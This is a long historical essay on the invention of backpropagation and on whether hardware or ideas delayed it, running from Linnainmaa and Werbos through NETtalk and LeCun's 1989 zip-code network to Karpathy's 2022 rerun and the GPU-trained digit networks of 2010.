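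Suppose a program adds 2 and 3 and multiplies the sum by 4. If an error turns the sum into 5.01, the result is 20.04 instead of 20, so the error in the sum is multiplied by four. Linnainmaa's procedure works backward from the result and finds this factor for every intermediate value in one pass. Multiplying each factor by the largest possible rounding error at that point, then adding the absolute values, gives an estimate of how wrong the result could be. Apart from a sign, these factors are the signals that backpropagation sends through a network, but Linnainmaa used them to estimate the error in a calculation rather than to adjust weights.

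The university had a small IBM computer, apparently a 1620, which multiplied by looking up products in a table in its memory. For heavy jobs, its researchers had to go to Copenhagen to use a 7094. Linnainmaa's master's thesis was in Finnish, and he published some of the results in English only in 1976. He did not promote the procedure as a way to get gradients with little computation, and Griewank reports little response to it before the late 1980s. Computers helped produce the idea here because they were inaccurate, and faster multiplication would have made no difference.

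### Werbos and the Harvard committee

Paul Werbos had the equations for backpropagation and wanted to use them on neural networks, and he spent about ten years trying to interest other people in the idea. Most of this account comes from his own interviews, which span more than three decades and are inconsistent on some points.

Werbos, a doctoral student in applied mathematics at Harvard, was looking for a mathematical model of intelligence. He had read in Freud that if A leads to B, and B carries an emotional charge, some of the charge flows back to A in proportion to the strength of the link. If the charge is an error signal and the link is a weight, this describes the backward pass. He also took computer courses, partly to get computer time, which was scarce.

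In 1970 or 1971 Werbos asked a professor, Yu-Chi Ho, to let him demonstrate the method. In *The National Science Foundation and Advancement in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a Mind Matters News podcast interview, Werbos says that he wanted to recognise characters and that Ho answered, "Not in a million years". Ho's reply is milder in a 1993 interview that Liu quotes, where he tells Werbos to prove some theorems first and accept an incomplete grade in the course. Ho and Bryson had recently written a textbook on optimal control that contains an algorithm mathematically similar to backpropagation. If Werbos remembers correctly, a leading expert on backward gradients did not expect them to work for pattern recognition. Neither version suggests that Ho was worried about computing time.

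By 1972 Werbos was proposing a larger system that would learn how the world works and choose its actions accordingly, with backpropagation as one part. The committee found the proposal too complicated and told him to get the backing of somebody reputable. Stephen Grossberg, who had built mathematical models of neurons, told him the work either had been done before or was wrong. Werbos also approached Marvin Minsky at MIT.

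### An argument about spikes

Minsky and Seymour Papert had published *Perceptrons* in 1969. They proved that networks with one adjustable layer cannot solve certain problems, and gave their opinion, without proof, that networks with more layers would be "sterile" too. Werbos told Minsky that he could train the extra layers. In the podcast, he says he offered to make Minsky a co-author to spare him embarrassment when the result came out.

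The method needed neurons whose output had a slope, but Minsky said that neurons send ones and zeros, as McCulloch and Pitts had assumed. Werbos, who had brought a neurophysiology textbook with recordings of real cells, argued that a single spike is all or nothing, but that spikes come in volleys whose strength varies continuously. He proposed a model neuron with a lower limit, an upper limit and a straight line between them, which fits the recordings and has a usable slope.

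Werbos has given different accounts of the reply. He told Olazaran that Minsky called the work unpromising. In the later interviews, he described Minsky as more worried than dismissive, because neither of them was a biologist and nobody would believe them if they contradicted the biologists. Minsky also remembered the idea. He told Olazaran that it was trivial and would usually get stuck in a local minimum, and that computers in 1970 were perhaps too slow for it. There is therefore good evidence that the idea reached Minsky, but the two men disagreed about why he turned it down.

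Minsky may also have had a bad experience with gradients. Werbos describes an earlier "jitters" machine that Minsky had experimented with. It was slow because it found slopes by nudging variables, which gave only one slope per cycle. If he had watched it fail, he would have had some reason to distrust the whole approach, even though backpropagation removed the main cause of the slowness.

### Forecasting nationalism

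Werbos went back to Harvard and cut the proposal down to a paper of about 20 pages on training a multilayer network. The committee now agreed that the method would work but considered it too simple for a doctorate. His financial support had ended, and for three months he lived in a cheap room in Roxbury, eating soybean soup and chicken-neck soup.

Karl Deutsch, the political scientist on the committee, found a solution. He had a theory of nationalism and social communication that, by Werbos's account, about ten graduate students had failed to fit to data. Werbos used a type of model that predicts each value in a series from earlier values and earlier prediction errors. The standard fitting procedure, the Box–Jenkins method, ran too slowly, so Werbos successfully used the backward calculation instead, writing a program for it.

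Werbos called the technique dynamic feedback. His 1974 thesis, *Beyond Regression*, proves a general version of the chain rule behind it and mentions neural networks as a possible use, but applies it to Deutsch's model. He also added the method to the Time Series Processor, a statistics program at MIT, as a command that anyone there could use. Slow computers made the method attractive because it reduced a calculation to a practical length.

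Hardware did not prevent people from inventing backpropagation or from running it. Engineers, a numerical analyst and a student of political forecasting all found it by 1974, using the computers of their day. Hardware may still have prevented a persuasive demonstration on a neural network, since fitting a political model with few parameters takes far less computing than training a network to recognize characters. Werbos never got to test this because, by his account, Ho turned down the character-recognition project before anyone had run it.

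### "Not the right person"

After his doctorate, Werbos tried to spread the method. In 1975 he gave his thesis to Laveen Kanal, a specialist in pattern recognition, who let it get buried under other papers. Kanal later wondered whether a title that mentioned multilayer neural networks would have helped, or whether he had been too "tuned away" from the subject to notice. In a 1978 article, Werbos said that dynamic feedback could calculate derivatives in a single sweep and might be useful for artificial intelligence, but the appendix explaining how was cut because of page limits. He then applied the method to a natural gas model at the Department of Energy, which held back publication until the second half of the 1980s because the results were politically awkward.

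Around 1980 Werbos asked for money to combine derivatives with multilayer networks. He told Olazaran that he applied in 1981 to Charles Smith, the director of an MIT centre where Werbos was working. Smith called the idea workable but said that Werbos was a civil servant and not the right person. According to the Mind Matters News interview, his boss at the Department of Energy refused him in 1980. The Department of Energy setting seems more likely, since Smith would hardly have called an MIT employee a civil servant. In both accounts, the man who refused him later helped fund Rumelhart's group.

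The abstract of *Applications of advances in nonlinear sensitivity analysis* (Werbos, 1982) also gives an office at the Department of Energy as the address for details and derivations. It lists neuron modelling last among the applications, after economic statistics and optimisation. The paper discusses networks of units working in parallel and explains that improving one requires derivatives that take little more computation than running the network. But a neural-network researcher would have had to find this in the proceedings of a conference on system modelling and then write to the office in Washington for the method.

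### A closed question

Olazaran attributes the failure to the closing of the controversy over neural networks. Minsky and Papert had spent years re-examining Rosenblatt's results, and by publishing late they got the last word. Werbos had an argument that could have reopened the question, but he was isolated and could not recruit the colleagues and sponsors he needed. In a later article, Olazaran argues that the official verdict against neural networks helped to justify symbolic AI as it rose. In that approach, programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules, and it had its own system for distributing money and authority.

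Membership and spending figures support part of this. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, reports that the main American association for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. The founders of the three leading laboratories all favoured the symbolic approach. In the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world together, mostly at MIT and Stanford and without formal competitive review. The field as a whole had enough people and computers, but Werbos had no way into it.

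A lack of allies is harder to separate from a lack of hardware because few people in the 1970s could buy their own powerful computer. Most researchers used one that belonged to a laboratory, and the laboratory's sponsors had a say in what ran on it. So a researcher without allies could be short of computing power even when the country had plenty.

"Closed" is also too strong a word for everyone's attitude. Olazaran himself points out that Minsky and Papert helped neural networks by identifying the problem that someone had to solve. Bernard Widrow, who built ADALINE, remembered more interest in neural networks after the book than before it, though the interest was negative. Werbos and Rumelhart both started from the problem of training extra layers. Papert, in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, admits that he is not neutral and complains that the usual history sounds like a fairy tale. He has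 a point, at least if that history blames a single villain, because Ho, Grossberg, Kanal and Smith all turned Werbos away or ignored him, and they had no common interest in protecting *Perceptrons*.

A striking result on a fast machine might have made up for Werbos's lack of allies. The Harvard committee first doubted his method and then thought it too simple, but it accepted his thesis once he had used the method to fit a model that other students had failed to fit. Experiments could have settled whether Minsky was right to worry about local minima. If Werbos had been able to demonstrate a network reading handwriting in 1974, it is hard to believe that everyone would have ignored it.

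Yet a result can't persuade people who haven't looked at it. Kanal had the thesis on his desk, and few people followed up Saito's simulation. Werbos also needed support before he could attempt anything large. Olazaran's account explains well why nobody gave him that support, but we can't learn from it what would have happened if he had received it.

### Were ideas plentiful?

*Automatic Differentiation* (2015), a survey of methods for computing derivatives, describes backpropagation's past as a "colorful history" of reinvention by independent researchers. This fits the sociologist Robert Merton's 1961 argument that scientific discoveries are normally made by several people independently, and that those made only once need special explanation.

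If Merton is right, repeated invention suggests that the necessary knowledge was in place and that someone was bound to put it together. That would suit a hardware explanation. The main ingredient was certainly old, since Leibniz had written down the chain rule in 1676. But the dates and purposes of the inventions complicate the picture:

| Date | Inventor | Purpose | Neural networks in view? |
|---|---|---|---|
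| 1960–62 | Kelley, Bryson, Dreyfus | Flight paths and other control problems | No |
| About 1965 | Ostrowski | Models of chemical processes | No |
| 1960s | Hachtel and colleagues | Design of electronic circuits | No |
| 1967–68 | Amari | Pattern classifiers | Yes |
| 1970 | Linnainmaa | Rounding errors | No |
| 1971–74 | Werbos | A model of intelligence, then political forecasting | Yes, but not in the thesis application |
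| 1980 | Speelpenning | Automatic generation of derivative programs | No |
| 1982–85 | Rumelhart, Parker, LeCun | Training hidden units | Yes |
| 1987 | Griewank | Optimisation | No |

Merton's argument works best when several people find the same thing at about the same time. Most of these inventions of backpropagation were years apart, and the later ones were necessary only because the earlier ones had not spread. Different fields used different names for the method, including "reverse mode" and "full adjoint method" (Werbos, 2006, *Backwards Differentiation in AD and Neural Nets*), so someone who needed it would not have known what to look up.

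Even specialists in optimisation missed the method. In 1982 Philip Wolfe was still correcting what he called a common misconception, that calculating a function of n variables and its gradient takes about n + 1 times as much work as calculating the function alone. He wrote that, with some care, the ratio was usually 1.5. Griewank reinvented the method in the summer of 1987, months after the best-known paper on backpropagation was published. A colleague at Argonne National Laboratory had challenged him to find a function whose gradient could not be calculated with about as much work as the function itself.

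The idea seems to have been easy to find for people who knew they needed many derivatives. Neural-network researchers with binary neurons didn't think of their problem that way, so the work in control engineering didn't help them. Kelley's and Linnainmaa's work therefore isn't enough to show that the idea lacked only adequate hardware before the 1980s, because an idea also has to be available to the people who would use it.

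The three inventions of 1982 to 1985 fit Merton's pattern much better, since they came close together and were all meant for neural networks. Werbos suspects that his work had spread by word of mouth. He remembers a party in Cambridge in the 1970s where a stranger told him about a "continuous feedback" technique that somebody was writing a thesis on. Rumelhart insisted that he had not heard of Werbos until well after publication, and no document contradicts him.

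Computers had become cheaper by then, which could explain the timing, but interest in neural networks had also revived. Rumelhart took up the subject after a conference in 1979, read what he could find, and asked why nobody could train a network with more than one layer. He had an answer in 1982 but put it aside for about two years, partly because the method took more than a thousand steps to learn anything and partly because Geoffrey Hinton was sure it would get stuck.

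## The backpropagation experiments of 1986: how much computing they used and which machines could have run them

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who wrote *Perceptrons* together, later disagreed about whether the experiments that revived neural networks had needed the computers of the 1980s. Papert wrote in 1988 that the new demonstrations all ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He went further in an interview with Olazaran, saying that a home computer could run them and that anybody could have done them without much funding even in the 1960s.

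Minsky told Olazaran that computers in 1970 were "perhaps too slow and expensive" for backpropagation. He also defended the doubts he and Papert had expressed in the book about whether networks with several layers could be trained efficiently. In the 1960s, he said, "efficiently" meant in a few thousand trials, but by the late 1980s a million was not so bad.

Both men had a position to protect. Papert wanted to show that the method was old and obvious, and Minsky wanted to show that his pessimism had been reasonable at the time. But we can check their claims, because the experimenters published the sizes of their networks and the number of training steps.

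### Exclusive-or and parity

The smallest of the famous experiments trained a network on exclusive-or. Rumelhart and colleagues ran through the four patterns 558 times, for 2,232 presentations in all. Olazaran gives the network one hidden unit, while *XOR*, an online demonstration of the experiment, gives it two. With one hidden unit, the inputs must also connect directly to the output, and the network has seven weights, including biases. With two, it has nine. At six FLOPs per weight per presentation, the run takes about 94,000 FLOPs with one hidden unit and 121,000 with two.

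Parity extends the same problem to more inputs. The output should be 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. For four inputs, Rumelhart and colleagues used four hidden units and one output, which gives 20 connections and five biases. The network learned the task after 2,825 passes through the 16 patterns, which amounts to 45,200 presentations and about 6.8 million FLOPs.

Exclusive-or therefore meets Minsky's 1960s standard of a few thousand trials, but parity does not. The number of trials is a poor measure of training time, however. On a machine like ADALINE, somebody might have to set 16 switches by hand for each trial. At ten seconds each, parity's 45,200 trials would take 126 hours. A trial on the parity network takes 150 floating-point operations, so a computer that performs 30,000 a second can run 200 trials a second.

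Minsky and Papert's published criticism was more about how training scaled with problem size than about its speed. In 1988 they wrote that nobody could tell whether 45,200 trials for four inputs was good or bad without knowing why the procedure needed so many. They expected gradient descent to become impractical on larger problems.

Parity is a severe test because each extra input doubles the number of patterns. The number of presentations rose about twentyfold from two inputs to four. If it kept rising at that rate, and the hidden layer grew with the input, six inputs would take about 270 million FLOPs and eight would take 9 billion. Two results are too few to establish a trend, but they show how a problem that looks tiny could soon require more computing than a researcher could get in 1970.

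### A network that learned to read aloud

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) took on a much larger problem in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*. Their network, NETtalk, turned written English into phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech. The rules of English spelling have many exceptions. For example, the "a" is long in "brave" and "gave" but short in "have". NETtalk took seven letters at a time as input and output the sound of the middle one, using the others as context. For the "c" in "a cat", the correct output is /k/.

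Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, one for each letter and three for punctuation and word boundaries, and only one of the 29 was on at a time. The 203 inputs fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 outputs that stood for features of speech, such as voicing, vowel height and stress. A speech synthesiser turned these outputs into sound.

The main training text was a transcript of 1,024 words spoken by a first-grade child. At first the network produced the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, which sounded like babbling. After ten passes through the text its speech was understandable, and after 50 it produced the right phoneme 95% of the time. On another 439 words from the same child, which were not used in training, it was right 78% of the time.

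Sejnowski played a tape of these stages at scientific meetings, according to Anderson and Rosenfeld's introduction to an earlier report on NETtalk in their 1988 anthology. DECtalk, a commercial program built from hand-written rules, pronounced English better but had taken years to develop, compared with a summer for NETtalk.

On the 1,000 most common English words, a network without hidden units levelled off at 82% accuracy, while one with 120 hidden units reached 98%. So a single layer, which researchers had known how to train with gradients since 1960, could have learned most of the task, and backpropagation removed most of the remaining errors.

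The amount of computing is less certain. Olazaran reports 50,000 training cycles and, citing Anderson and Rosenfeld, about 12 hours of processor time on a VAX, a computer that many university departments owned in the 1980s. He does not say whether a cycle is a letter or a word. The original paper shows that a cycle is a word, because its learning curve counts words and 50 passes through 1,024 words make 51,200.

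The 12-hour figure is then hard to explain. Sejnowski and Rosenberg reported that a network of 10,000 weights learned at about two letters per second on a VAX-11/780 with a floating-point accelerator. NETtalk had 18,629 weights, so it would have learned at slightly more than one letter per second, or about 46,000 letters in 12 hours. If a word and the space after it average five characters, 50,000 words would need 65 hours, which agrees with the paper's remark that training took "a few days". The 12-hour figure may come from an earlier run, or someone may have mistaken letters for words.

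By the usual rule, 50,000 letters take 5.6 billion FLOPs and 50,000 words take 28 billion. The second total has better support, but it counts the full arithmetic for every weight. Only seven of the 203 inputs are on at once, so a program that skipped the zeros would need about 14,000 operations per letter instead of 112,000. It would need about another 75,000 per word to update the weights, because Sejnowski and Rosenberg used a running average of recent slopes. That comes to about a quarter of the 28 billion, so a carefully written program could have finished in the same time on a machine four times slower.

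### The same runs on older machines

To convert these totals into hours, we need the speed a program would have reached in practice, which is usually well below the maker's maximum. Dongarra's *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software* compared computers on a standard task written in Fortran. Cunningham (1986) posted some of the results to an online discussion group in *desktop super computers* and warned that many of the ratings were well below the machines' theoretical performance.

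The speeds in the table below are estimates, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of two or three:

- For the IBM 704, the bare loop described earlier takes 360 microseconds per multiplication and addition, which gives 5,600 FLOPs per second.
- The IBM 7090 had a memory cycle of 2.18 microseconds, compared with the 704's 12. If its instructions took the same number of cycles, it performed about 30,000.
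- The CDC 6600, a supercomputer of the 1960s, had a maximum of about three million, and Intel's 8087 chip about 50,000. The table assumes that a program reached a sixth of that.
- For the VAX, NETtalk's own learning speed implies 120,000.

| Machine | Introduced | FLOPs per second | Exclusive-or | Four-input parity | NETtalk, 50,000 letters | NETtalk, 50,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 704 | 1954 | 5,600 | 22 seconds | 20 minutes | 12 days | 58 days |
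| IBM 7090 | 1959 | 30,000 | 4 seconds | 4 minutes | 52 hours | 11 days |
| CDC 6600 | 1964 | 500,000 | 0.2 seconds | 14 seconds | 3 hours | 16 hours |
| VAX-11/780 with accelerator | 1977 | 120,000 | 1 second | 1 minute | 13 hours | 65 hours |
| IBM PC with 8087 | 1981 | 8,000 | 15 seconds | 14 minutes | 8 days | 41 days |

Papert is right about the exclusive-or and parity experiments. Even the IBM 704 could have run them, some thirty years before anyone published the results. It would have been about as fast on them as a personal computer of the early 1980s.

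NETtalk is a closer case, but the best computers of 1970 could have trained it overnight. The 6600 was about four times as fast as the VAX that Sejnowski and Rosenberg used, and it went on sale 13 years earlier. The 7090 would have been slow, and its memory was too small to store each number in its own word. It held 32,768 words, and NETtalk needed 18,629 weights and as many running averages. A programmer would have had to pack two numbers into one word or give up the averaging. The 6600 could have up to 131,072 words.

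Minsky's word "expensive" is more accurate than "slow". IBM rented out a typical 7090 for about $63,500 a month, or some $360 an hour if a customer used it for eight hours every working day. At that rate the parity run would have cost $23 and NETtalk more than $90,000. A 6600 sold for about $2.4 million, or around $230 an hour when spread over five years of working days. At that rate NETtalk would have cost about $3,600, plus the operators' wages and the electricity.

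Sejnowski and Rosenberg also trained a network with 120 hidden units on a dictionary of 20,012 words. The network, which had already learned the 1,000 common words, reached 90% accuracy after five passes. If the words averaged seven letters, those passes required nearly 120 billion FLOPs. They would have taken 11 days on a VAX, 45 on a 7090 and almost three on a 6600. Even in 1987, Sejnowski and Rosenberg's computers limited them to small networks. This was partly why they chose a window of seven letters, although a window of 11 reached 97.5% after 55 passes, compared with 95% for seven. They thanked Bell Communications Research for computing support.

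### Failed runs, waiting and permission

The table gives the time for one successful run by somebody who already knows which settings work. A researcher who doesn't know will need many more runs. In the *XOR* demonstration, about two out of hundreds of runs got stuck in a local minimum. It took those hundreds of runs to find out that failure was rare, though 300 would take only 20 minutes on a 7090.

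The extra experiments would have added much more computing time for NETtalk. Sejnowski and Rosenberg varied the number of hidden units, tried windows of three to 11 letters, added a second hidden layer and repeated the training from different random weights. A dozen runs of NETtalk's size would have taken more than four months on a 7090 and about eight days on a 6600.

The wait for results could matter more than the running time. At many computing centres of the 1960s, a user handed in a deck of punched cards and collected the printout hours later, or the next day. If someone needed 20 attempts to find a good learning rate for the parity network, the 7090 would run them in 80 minutes, but at one attempt a day they would take a working month. On a computer with a terminal, the same person could finish in an afternoon. An estimate in FLOPs doesn't include this advantage of later machines.

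Researchers also needed permission from the machine's owner. Papert, who thought the experiments were easy, told Olazaran that anyone who had wanted to work on backpropagation in the 1960s or 1970s "wouldn't have gotten much funding". Olazaran cites a report estimating that the Pentagon's research agency supplied about 75% of the money for AI in the United States from 1964 to 1974. A researcher had to convince a sponsor before running an experiment that cost tens of thousands of dollars, but a department with its own VAX could let a graduate student run one over a weekend.

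Limited access to computers is therefore a plausible reason why nobody built something like NETtalk in 1970. It is a weak reason for the absence of smaller demonstrations, since a four-minute job would have been a small load for most computing centres. Small demonstrations may not have been enough to persuade anybody, as Amari's student Saito had found. But Rumelhart and his colleagues did persuade people with exclusive-or and parity, among other examples, so the size of the experiment can't have been the only thing that mattered.

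### How Rumelhart and Hinton changed their minds

The inventors themselves needed persuading. David Rumelhart derived the method in 1982 by extending Widrow and Hoff's single-layer rule. He treated a multilayer network as if it were linear, worked out how to train it, and then added the sigmoids. He recognised only afterwards that the result was gradient descent. It was slow, and Geoffrey Hinton argued against it, citing local minima and Rosenblatt's problem that hidden units which start out equal never learn different things.

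Hinton did try backpropagation once, expecting that a network that learned one thing and then another would relearn the first very quickly. The network didn't, and he concluded that backpropagation was not very interesting, an inference he later called crazy. Sejnowski and Rosenberg afterwards found a similar fast-relearning effect with backpropagation. When they randomly disturbed NETtalk's trained weights, the network recovered much faster than it had originally learned.

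Rumelhart also avoided backpropagation. He and James McClelland wanted a network to learn the past tenses of English verbs, and they designed such elaborate input features by hand that one layer of weights was enough. At a meeting in Pittsburgh in 1983, he had slides ready for a talk on backpropagation but gave a different talk he had also prepared.

Hinton preferred the Boltzmann machine, whose binary units switch on and off at random. It learns in two phases. In the first, the program fixes the inputs and outputs at their correct values, lets the hidden units switch until their average activity settles, and strengthens the connection between any two units that are on together. In the second, it fixes only the inputs and weakens the connection between any two units that are on together. The net change in each weight depends on the difference between the two phases in how often its units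 are on together. The rule uses information only about the two units that the weight connects, and Hinton thought that the brain must work this way.

In simulation, though, the Boltzmann machine was extremely slow, because the program has to estimate the difference from random samples. Suppose two units are on together 52% of the time in the first phase and 50% in the second. With 100 samples from each phase, the typical error in the difference is about seven percentage points, while the difference itself is only two points. Reducing the error to a third of the difference takes about 11,000 samples from each phase. Backpropagation calculates the slope for an example without sampling.

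Hinton said that if it hadn't been for computer simulations, he would still believe in the Boltzmann machine. He spent more than a year trying to improve it. The networks learned well at first but got worse if he kept training them, which he called "going sour". It took him several weeks to find out why. As the weights grew, the units no longer had time to settle, and the network became trapped in local minima, the same fault for which he had dismissed backpropagation. He went back to backpropagation in what he described as a moment of desperation, and programmed it himself after his students refused.

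By the spring of 1985 he and Rumelhart were writing their paper and running many experiments for it. In these experiments the method led to solutions "in virtually every case", which was their evidence that local minima were rarely a problem. Minsky and Papert objected, correctly, that this evidence came from small problems and had no theory behind it. It was still the best evidence available, and no one could have obtained it without a computer.

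The strongest argument for hardware in the story of 1986 is that cheap computing let Hinton keep testing a beautiful theory until he gave it up. Such a research programme uses far more machine time than any one published experiment. A VAX running day and night for a year performs about 3.8 trillion FLOPs. A 7090 would need four years to do the same work, and a 6600 would need three months.

But hardware can't account for the delay between 1982 and 1985. Sejnowski's tenfold speedup was available from 1983, and Hinton and Rumelhart had access to computers and to the method. They spent most of that period on other ideas because they expected those to work better.

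### From 200 researchers to 1,200

Other researchers changed their minds much faster. Olazaran cites two studies by Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere, who counted authors in a database of 2,740 abstracts and later surveyed 700 researchers. According to the first study, the field grew from 200 to 1,200 people, with the fastest growth, at a rate of 60%, between 1986 and 1988. At 60% a year, a field takes almost four years to grow sixfold, so the figure of 200 probably dates from before 1986. Of the 700 researchers surveyed, 150 said they had entered the field in 1986 and 160 in 1987.

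Attendance at conferences rose even more steeply:

| Meeting | Participants |
|---|---|
| Santa Barbara, 1985 | 60 |
| Snowbird, April 1986 | 160 |
| San Diego, June 1987 | 1,500 |
| Second international conference, 1988 | 2,200 |

Nobody at the Snowbird meeting recognised Bernard Widrow. When a speaker mentioned something Widrow had done in 1963, he raised his hand and introduced himself.

Papert told Olazaran that he didn't believe the field had taken off because of backpropagation. He is at least partly right, since the first of these meetings took place before the 1986 papers appeared, and physicists were already moving into neural networks by then. But backpropagation spread quickly once people could read about it. The *Introduction* to the 1986 papers in Anderson and Rosenfeld's anthology calls it the most popular learning algorithm for multilayer networks as of mid-1987.

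Government money mostly arrived after the 1986 experiments. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a study of neural networks in October 1987. The study led to a proposal for an eight-year, $390 million programme, and the agency approved $33 million for 28 months.

Computers had been getting cheaper for decades, so falling prices don't explain such a sudden change well, but they may explain why the newcomers could act on their interest so quickly. An electrical engineer or a physicist who read the 1986 papers could try the method on a computer that was already in the building. The two most common backgrounds in the 1990 survey were electrical engineering (34% of respondents) and the physical sciences (19%).

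Less is known about which computers the experiments ran on. Papert spoke of small machines and mentioned PCs and Apples. NETtalk's VAX performed about 60,000 multiply-accumulates per second. LeCun later said that continuous neurons became practical at a million per second, roughly 16 times that speed.

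## Handwritten digits, 1989 to 2022: old methods rerun on new machines

LeCun's early work allows a more direct comparison of hardware and ideas. In 1989 he and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a network to read handwritten zip codes. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained nearly the same network on a laptop, then modernised the methods and added data in separate steps. In 2010 a Swiss group had instead kept the old method but used far more computing power. These reruns are among the closest things to controlled experiments in this history, though neither is perfect.

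### Three days on a Sun workstation

In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) used digits from mail that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. They converted each digit to a greyscale image of 16 by 16 pixels. They trained a network with about 1,000 units and 9,760 adjustable weights on 7,291 digits and kept another 2,007 for testing.

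Training took 23 passes through the training digits, or 167,693 presentations, and lasted three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation. The network then misread 5.0% of the test digits but only 0.14% of the training digits. Researchers call this overfitting. The network has partly memorised its examples, which doesn't help it read new ones.

The network was convolutional, meaning that small detectors scan the image and use the same weights at every position. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, by Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, gives the detailed design of a second convolutional network, which they built soon afterwards. Its first layer had four detectors, each covering 5 by 5 pixels at 576 positions, which makes 59,904 connections but only 104 different weights.

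Sharing weights lets a network learn from fewer examples because it has far fewer weights to learn. It doesn't reduce the arithmetic, since each position still needs its own multiplications. The group believed that a fully connected network powerful enough for the task would have far too many weights to work on new digits. Their solution relied on the idea that a detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful in others.

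Because of the sharing, we have to count FLOPs by connection and not by weight. A forward pass took about 64,000 multiply-accumulates, so the whole run took about 64 billion FLOPs, a little over twice the higher estimate for NETtalk. Spread over three days, that is 250,000 FLOPs per second, or 125,000 multiply-accumulates, an eighth of LeCun's threshold for practical continuous neurons. (The workstation's top speed was presumably higher.)

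At the speed assumed earlier, a CDC 6600 could have trained the network in a day and a half, 25 years before anyone did. It would have had to read the digits from tape or disk, because their 1.9 million pixel values would not have fitted in its memory even with ten packed into each word. Somebody would also have had to prepare the digit images. For the 1989 work, Postal Service contractors scanned the envelopes, found the zip codes and separated the digits. Le Cun and colleagues called some of these steps very hard tasks in themselves.

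The second network shows how much the data limited the results. The group added printed digits to both the training and test sets, and the error rate was 3.4%. But every error was on a handwritten digit, so the rate for handwriting alone was about 4.6%, not much better than before. A faster computer would have done little about most of these errors, since about half came from badly separated digits and another quarter from digits with the wrong label.

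Three days may have been close to the longest training run the group would plan for. In an online argument about whether slow computers had held neural networks back, a commenter called rahen pointed out that a Sun workstation had been enough to train LeNet-5, a later digit network with some 65,000 weights. He blamed the datasets and the way people thought about the problem. Another commenter replied by quoting a paper on LeNet-5, according to which such a complex network would have needed several weeks of training and more data than were available in 1989, so the researchers did not even consider it. Several weeks is only about ten times as long as three days, which suggests that slow hardware can rule out an experiment well before making it impossible.

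### Karpathy's reruns

Karpathy described his experiment in *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now* (2022). He believed the original digits had been lost, so he took digits from MNIST, a larger standard collection, and shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels. His training and test sets were the same sizes as those used in 1989. He had to guess some details, such as which units in two of the layers were connected, and he used ordinary gradient descent where the 1989 group had used a more elaborate version.

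His laptop, a MacBook Air, finished the 23 passes in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast as the Sun workstation. The network made 82 errors on the 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 in 1989, a difference that could easily come from the substitute digits. With the network, the data and the number of passes fixed, better hardware produced much the same result in less time.

When Karpathy tried an A100, a powerful data-centre graphics processor, training was slower than on the laptop. The network was too small and the program handled only one digit at a time, so most of the processor was probably idle. He estimated that processing all the digits together would make training about a hundred times faster.

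Karpathy then brought in later methods, keeping each change as he added the next:

- He replaced the squared error with a measure that treats the outputs as probabilities.
- He switched to AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight and also pulls the weights slightly towards zero.
- He shifted the training digits at random by up to one pixel in each direction.
- He added dropout, which switches off some units at random during training so that the network can't depend too much on any one of them. At the same time he changed the units to rectified ones, which output zero for a negative sum and pass on a positive sum unchanged.

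Finally, he reran the old methods on 50,000 training digits, about seven times as many as before, and then tried the new methods on the larger dataset.

| Version | Passes | Test errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1989 | 23 | 102 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's rerun | 23 | 82 | 4.09% |
| + new measure of error | 23 | 87 | 4.38% |
| + AdamW | 23 | 72 | 3.59% |
| + shifted digits | 60 | 43 | 2.19% |
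| + dropout and rectified units | 80 | 32 | 1.59% |
| Old methods, 50,000 digits | 100 | 54 | 2.74% |
| New methods, 50,000 digits | – | 24 | 1.25% |

The new methods removed 50 of the 82 errors, or about 60%, without new data and without slowing the finished network. This is good evidence for an ideas explanation, because a researcher who knew these methods in 1989 could have made the network far more accurate on the same machine. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), a set of course materials, now has students repeat the exercise under the same restrictions.

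But the methods also needed extra computing. With training kept at 23 passes, the errors fell only from 82 to 72, which could be partly chance on a test of this size. Another 40 errors disappeared after changes that needed longer training, because shifting digits and switching off units make each pass harder to learn from. Karpathy found that extra passes alone did not help much, so the gain required both the methods and the longer training. Even so, 80 passes would have taken the Sun only ten or eleven days.

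As with NETtalk, finding out what works would have taken much longer than the final run. Twenty trials of ten and a half days each would have taken seven months on the Sun, while the laptop can run all 20 in less than two hours.

Using the larger dataset also depended partly on faster hardware. A hundred passes through 50,000 digits make five million presentations, 30 times as many as in 1989. Even if the Bell Labs group had obtained the labelled digits, the Sun would have needed three months for that many presentations.

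How much of the progress we credit to methods and how much to data also depends on which we add first, and only one order occurred historically. Adding the methods first removes 50 errors, and adding the data then removes another eight. Adding the data first removes 28, and adding the methods then removes another 30. Both reduce overfitting, so whichever is added second removes fewer errors than it would have if added first.

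Karpathy ran out of easy improvements at an error rate of about 1.5%. He tried a miniature transformer with roughly the same number of weights and operations, but it could not match the convolutional network. He concluded that further progress would have to come from a larger network, and that in 1989 he would eventually have been stuck without a bigger computer, even with all his knowledge. He also noted that many later inventions, such as ways of stabilising the training of very large networks, only become relevant in such networks. His test couldn't measure how useful those inventions are, because they have almost no benefit in a network as small as the 1989 one.

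The digits Karpathy used in 2022 were probably cleaner than the postal digits used in 1989. If three-quarters of the errors on the postal digits came from badly separated digits and wrong labels, modern methods might have removed fewer than 60% of those errors.

### Plain networks on a graphics processor

By 2010, researchers built the best digit recognisers by combining convolutional networks with other classifiers or training them in several stages. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether any of this complexity was necessary. They took the plainest kind of network, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and trained it with ordinary backpropagation from random starting weights.

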